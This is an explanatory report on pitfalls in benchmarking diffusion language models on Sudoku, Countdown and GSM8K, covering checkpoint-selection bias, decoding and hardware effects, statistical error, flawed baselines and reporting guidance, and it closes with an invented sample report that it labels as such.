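Zhao and colleagues tested their reinforcement-learning models every 100 training steps from step 600 and reported the best results, but they tested the untrained model only once. Training on Countdown lasted 5,000 steps, so the reported score could be the best of 45 checkpoints.

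Picking the best of many noisy scores raises the reported score even if every checkpoint is equally good. For k independent scores with standard error σ, the expected excess is

E[best score] − true accuracy ≈ c_k · σ,

where c_k is about 1.5 for 10 scores and 2.2 for 45. With 256 questions and an accuracy of 31 percent, σ is 2.9 points, so the excess could reach about six points. The real figure should be lower, because all the checkpoints answer the same questions and neighbouring ones give similar answers.

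Zhao and colleagues chose the best checkpoint separately for each generation length, while Wang and colleagues chose the checkpoint for each model with the highest average over the three lengths. When Wang and colleagues instead chose the best checkpoint for 256 tokens alone, wd1's Sudoku score at that length rose from 32.1 to 35.7 percent, and the better SPG version's score rose from 94.0 to 95.6 percent.

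All of these rules use the test questions to choose the checkpoint, so Wang and colleagues also chose checkpoints on half of the test set and scored them on the other half. These are the Countdown averages over the three lengths, in percent.

| Model | Chosen on the test questions | Chosen on separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, untrained | 17.5 | 18.2 |
| diffu-GRPO | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| wd1 | 50.6 | 48.4 |
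| UniGRPO | 48.2 | 45.6 |
| SPG, better version | 69.9 | 68.0 |

Every trained model scored lower on the separate questions, while the untrained model scored slightly higher. Diffu-GRPO's gain over the untrained model shrank from 14.6 to 7.8 points. Some of that could be chance, since each half has only 128 questions. SPG's lead over wd1 stayed at about 19 points, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the selection rule.

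Training settings can cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues chose SPG's β parameter based on accuracy on the test questions. The simpler version of SPG averaged 86.1 percent on Sudoku with β at 1.0 and 29.3 percent with β at 2.0. Diffu-GRPO and wd1 ran with their published instructions, so SPG had an advantage in tuning.

### Decoding can reverse a result

Wang and colleagues also tested each model with six decoding methods at 256 tokens. These are four of the results for untrained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, in percent.

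| Decoding | GSM8K | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 32, most confident first | 77.2 | 16.8 | 27.7 |
| Blocks of 64, most confident first | 78.6 | 27.3 | 32.6 |
| Whole row, random order | 52.7 | 13.3 | 27.1 |
| Whole row, most confident first | 23.9 | 0.0 | 68.3 |

With the weights, prompt and length unchanged, letting LLaDA fill in the whole row in order of confidence raised its Sudoku score by 40 points but made it fail every Countdown problem.

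End-of-sequence overflow could explain both effects, because it leaves room only for a short reply, which suits 4×4 Sudoku but is too short for arithmetic. Wang and colleagues don't report response lengths for these runs, so this explanation is untested.

Whole-row decoding doesn't guarantee a good Sudoku score, since Dream also used it in the d1 setting and didn't score well. The prompts differed, and Wang and colleagues' examples of written reasoning may have affected the scores.

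### Telling a protocol effect from chance

A test set is a sample of the puzzles that an evaluator could have used. As before, the standard error for a share p of n puzzles is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The table gives the standard error in percentage points.

| Accuracy | 100 puzzles | 500 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 1.0 |

About 95 percent of the time, a score falls within about two standard errors of the true accuracy. A score of 50 percent is consistent with a true accuracy of 40 to 60 percent on a test of 100 puzzles, and about 46 to 54 percent on a test of 500. Halving the standard error takes four times as many puzzles. Davis and colleagues tested their small solver on 422,786 puzzles, so the standard error of its 99.999 percent score is about 0.0005 percentage points.

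The formula fails at the extremes. If a model solves 100 puzzles out of 100, the formula gives an error of zero, but the model could still fail on up to about 3 percent of all such puzzles. In general, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after no failures in n puzzles is about 3/n.

The formula also applies only to exact-match accuracy. Wrong cells tend to occur in the same puzzles, so 100 puzzles with eight blanks each don't count as 800 independent tests. For per-cell accuracy, the standard error is the standard deviation of each puzzle's share of correct cells, divided by the square root of the number of puzzles.

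For two models tested on different puzzles, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Suppose model A solves 62 percent and model B solves 54 percent. With 100 puzzles each, the 8-point gap has a standard error of 7.0 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 500 puzzles each, the standard error is 3.1 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

If both models answer the same puzzles, a paired comparison is usually more precise. Puzzles that both models solve, or that both fail, reveal nothing about which is better. Let b be the number that only A solves and c the number that only B solves. Then

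gap = (b − c)/n,  SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose A and B again score 62 and 54 percent, but this time on the same 100 puzzles, with b = 10 solved only by A and c = 2 solved only by B. The standard error is 3.4 points, about half what it was for separate puzzles. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4 percent of the time. With b = 26 and c = 18, the scores stay the same, but the standard error is 6.6 points and the gap could easily be chance. Readers can't tell which case applies from the two percentages alone, so evaluators should publish each model's result on every puzzle.

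If a gap between two scores is well beyond its standard error, the choice of puzzles is unlikely to explain it. A difference in protocol still could, so the gap alone doesn't show that one model is better. One way to check is to compare both groups' scores for a model that neither changed, such as untrained LLaDA on Countdown. If those scores differ by as much as the gap in question, the protocols are the more likely cause.

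### Seeds, hardware and precision

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices a program makes. When the temperature is above zero, a model can solve a puzzle in one run and fail it in the next. Averaging over several seeds removes only this part of the uncertainty. If the model solves puzzle i with probability pᵢ, and the evaluator runs each of n puzzles k times, the variance of the average score is

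[Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k] / n.

Repeated runs don't reduce the variance that comes from differences between puzzles. Suppose a model scores 50 percent on 100 puzzles. If it has a 50 percent chance of solving each puzzle, averaging ten runs cuts the standard error from 5.0 to 1.6 points. If it always solves half of the puzzles and never solves the others, the standard error stays at 5.0 points regardless of the number of runs.

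Scores on small benchmarks vary the most. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-examined published results in mathematics and concluded that many were too optimistic. Scores changed with the seed, decoding settings, prompt format, hardware and software. The popular benchmarks AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 have only 30 to 40 problems each, so a single answer can shift a score by more than three points. At 50 percent accuracy on 30 problems, the standard error is 9 points.

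Scores also vary with the random seed used in training. Miele and Bogunovic trained their small Sudoku models with three seeds and tested them on 2,000 hard puzzles. One version scored 56.2 percent, plus or minus 2.2 points across seeds. The standard error from sampling 2,000 puzzles is only 1.1 points, so a larger test set would do little here to reduce the uncertainty about the training method.

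Hardware can change a model's response because different GPUs may add numbers in different orders, and rounding can make the order affect the result. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. A tiny difference can change which token is most probable, and the rest of the response can then change too.

Zhang and colleagues measured this effect with LLaDA-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. They ran eight nearly identical prompts on four types of GPU in BF16. With one token per step, scores on the other GPUs differed from those on an L40 by up to 0.84 points, or 11 of the 1,319 problems. With several tokens per step, the largest difference was 1.06 points. The average differences were only 0.3 to 0.4 points, but with one token per step, a different prompt scored best on each of the four GPUs.

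They then repeated the test with several tokens per step in FP32, a 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors. All eight scores were identical on the L40 and the A100. FP32 takes more memory and computing time, and a model's FP32 score can still differ from its BF16 score.

The software that runs a model can affect its score more than the GPU does. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which one model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five of these programs, with the weights, prompts, precision and hardware held fixed. Some of that variation came from different default settings, which an evaluator can correct. Among papers that used locally run models and released no code, only about 36 percent named the program.

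### Eight runs that could explain the Dream gap

None of these sources of noise comes close to explaining Dream's 89.6-point gap. An experiment with two lengths, two wordings and two layouts could show what does. Every combination gets a run:

| Run | Length | Reply requested | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | Solution only | Four lines |
| 2 | 24 | Solution only | 16-digit string |
| 3 | 24 | Tagged reasoning | Four lines |
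| 4 | 24 | Tagged reasoning | 16-digit string |
| 5 | 256 | Solution only | Four lines |
| 6 | 256 | Solution only | 16-digit string |
| 7 | 256 | Tagged reasoning | Four lines |
| 8 | 256 | Tagged reasoning | 16-digit string |

Run 1 resembles the Dream setting and run 8 the d1 setting. All eight runs should use the same 500 puzzles, the same statement of the rules, one solved example in the matching layout, and the same decoding, with one token per step. Four of the runs take 24 steps per puzzle and the other four take 256, for a total of 560,000 forward passes. Two more runs with the exact original prompts would test whether the setup reproduces the published scores.

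Comparing runs 1 and 5 measures the effect of length on direct answers, the most important missing result. Comparing runs 1 and 2 measures the effect of layout, and comparing runs 5 and 7 measures the effect of asking for reasoning.

Runs 3 and 4 can't succeed under a strict parser, because a complete tagged reply doesn't fit in 24 tokens. As a result, length can't have a single effect that applies to both wordings. Suppose, purely as an example, that the scores with the four-line layout were:

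| | 24 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 98% | 95% |
| Tagged reasoning | 0% | 10% |

The extra length lowers the score by 3 points with one wording and raises it by 10 with the other, so the average gain of 3.5 points describes neither case. Because of this interaction, the 88-point drop can't be divided into fixed shares for length and wording. Changing the length first attributes −3 points to length and −85 to wording, while changing the wording first attributes −98 to wording and +10 to length. The evaluator should therefore report all eight scores and compare them in pairs, without averaging over the impossible runs.

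Wang and colleagues' decoding results suggest also repeating the four long runs with blocks of 32. In every run, the evaluator should also count the tokens before the first end-of-sequence token and score the replies with both a strict and a lenient parser. For example, if run 8 produced correct grids in the wrong format, a lenient parser would find them.

### When the baseline is too low

A reported gain from training is the difference between a model's scores before and after training, so an error in the first score can create an apparent gain. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Several had reported surprising results, such as better reasoning after training with random rewards, on a single example, or on the model's own confidence.

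In most of the seven papers, the scores before training were far below those in the official Qwen releases or in standardised tests such as those in *A Sober Look*. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly. Suppose a paper measures 40 percent before training and 58 percent after, but a correct test of the original model gives 60. The paper would report a gain of 18 points, although the trained model scored two points below the original.

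Chandak and colleagues argue that the right format, a better parser, the recommended temperature and solved examples could have matched these gains without any training. Their criticism fits the earlier finding that rewarding a Qwen model only for its answer format improved its mathematics score.

Training may have improved a model even if its reported baseline was too low. If a better prompt raises the original model's score, it might raise the trained model's score too. A fair comparison therefore requires testing both models under the better protocol, because comparing scores from different protocols again mixes the effects of training and testing.

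Later work suggests that some of the surprising results are real but limited to certain conditions. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the conflicting conclusions to how well a model already suits the task before training. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues point to the training algorithm. They tested a choice between two actions with equal average rewards. GRPO, the method that diffu-GRPO adapts, still came to favour whichever action the model had preferred at the start. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, didn't show this bias. Training with uninformative rewards could therefore strengthen a habit the model already had, and raise its score if the habit was a good one.

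The same question applies to Dream's gain in the d1 setting. Ou and colleagues also published the untrained model's high score in the Dream setting, so readers can see that much of the gain has to do with the format.

### Which score to report

An evaluator can report the score under one fixed protocol, the average over several protocols, or each model's best score. The choice can change the winner, as in Wang and colleagues' Sudoku results at 256 tokens:

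| Summary | UniGRPO | SPG, simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: blocks of 32, most confident first | 67.0% | 88.5% |
| Average over six decoding methods | 71% | 82% |
| Best of the six | 95.6% | 88.9% |

SPG leads UniGRPO by 21.5 points under the fixed protocol and by 11 on average, but UniGRPO leads by 6.7 if each method uses its best setting. The better version of SPG reached 96.2 percent with blocks of 16, so SPG's best score is still slightly higher than UniGRPO's.

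A fixed protocol shows which model does better under its particular conditions. It suits a company that has already chosen a prompt and a token budget, or a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of one change. But the conditions may favour one model. Bertolani and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a standard protocol for diffusion models, so there isn't yet a neutral choice.

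An average over prompts estimates how well a model will do for users whose wording the evaluator can't predict. The average depends on which prompts are included and can hide one on which the model fails completely, so the range of scores should appear beside it.

A model's score at its best setting shows what it can do after someone has tuned the settings for it. This score matters to a developer who will do that tuning, or to a safety researcher who needs to know whether a model has a dangerous ability. The evaluator should search equally hard for every model, choose each model's setting on practice puzzles, and then score the model on new ones. Choosing and scoring on the same puzzles biases the score upward, just as reporting the best checkpoint does.

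For a general comparison of models, the safest main score is the average with its range, reported alongside the fixed and best scores. Scores for direct answers and written reasoning should stay separate under all three approaches.

### What the guidance recommends

For diffusion models, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting results on several prompt templates, using the same type of GPU throughout (or FP32 if that isn't possible), and publishing the template, decoding parameters, generation length and hardware.

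Verma recommends reporting every score with the limit on generation length, the distribution of actual lengths, the share of responses that reached the limit, and the conditions that stop a response. For a model with a reasoning mode, reasoning tokens should be reported separately from answer tokens.

The effort setting also belongs in the report. Davis and colleagues published it for their frontier models, along with the token limit, the time limit and the number of provider errors. A reader who later sees a higher score for the same model can check whether the new test allowed more effort.

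Official guidance is recent and voluntary. NIST released the initial public draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, in January 2026 and accepted comments until March 31. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on research into the reliability of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) refers evaluators of agents to the NIST document. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, so it offers little help to someone with two conflicting scores.

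A companion NIST report, AI 800-3, deals with statistics. NIST applied generalised linear mixed models to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

log(pᵢₘ / (1 − pᵢₘ)) = abilityₘ − difficultyᵢ,

where pᵢₘ is the probability that model m answers question i correctly. Because it estimates the difficulty of each question, it can separate variation between questions from other variation. It often gives more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques, but the results depend on its assumptions. For a single Sudoku test, the standard error and a paired comparison are usually enough.

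### A sample report

The following report is an illustration. The model and all the results are invented.

**Test conditions**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the model solve 4×4 Sudokus directly and with written reasoning? |
| Model | Example-7B-Instruct, a diffusion model, release 1.2, no further training |
| Puzzles | 500 generated puzzles, eight blanks each, one solution each; file and generator seed published |
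| Prompts | Five templates per mode, all published; one solved example; grid on four lines; chat template on |
| Generation length | 24 tokens for direct answers, 256 for written reasoning |
| Decoding | Temperature 0; one token per step; blocks of 32 for reasoning, whole row for direct answers |
| Software and hardware | Program and version named; one A100 GPU; FP32; one puzzle at a time |
| Scoring | Exact match with the solution; parser accepts four lines or a 16-digit string; code published |
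| Selection | Length and block size chosen on 100 separate practice puzzles; six settings tried per mode |

**Results**

| Measure | Direct answers | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved, main template | 470 of 500 (94.0%) | 310 of 500 (62.0%) |
| 95 percent interval | 91.9–96.1% | 57.7–66.3% |
| Mean over five templates | 93.1% | 58.4% |
| Lowest and highest template | 91.0%, 94.6% | 51.2%, 64.0% |
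| Per-cell accuracy, main template | 98.0% | 80.1% |
| No readable answer | 2 (0.4%) | 45 (9.0%) |
| Tokens before the end marker, median and 95th percentile | 19, 19 | 171, 240 |
| Responses that filled every position | 0% | 4% |
| Repeat on an L40 GPU, main template | 470 solved | 310 solved |

On the main template, the model solved 298 puzzles both with direct answers and with written reasoning, 172 only with direct answers, 12 only with written reasoning, and 18 with neither. Accuracy was 32.0 percentage points higher with direct answers, with a paired standard error of 2.3 points.

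Under these conditions, Example-7B-Instruct solved 94.0 percent of the puzzles when it gave only the solution in 24 tokens and 62.0 percent when it wrote out its reasoning in 256 tokens.
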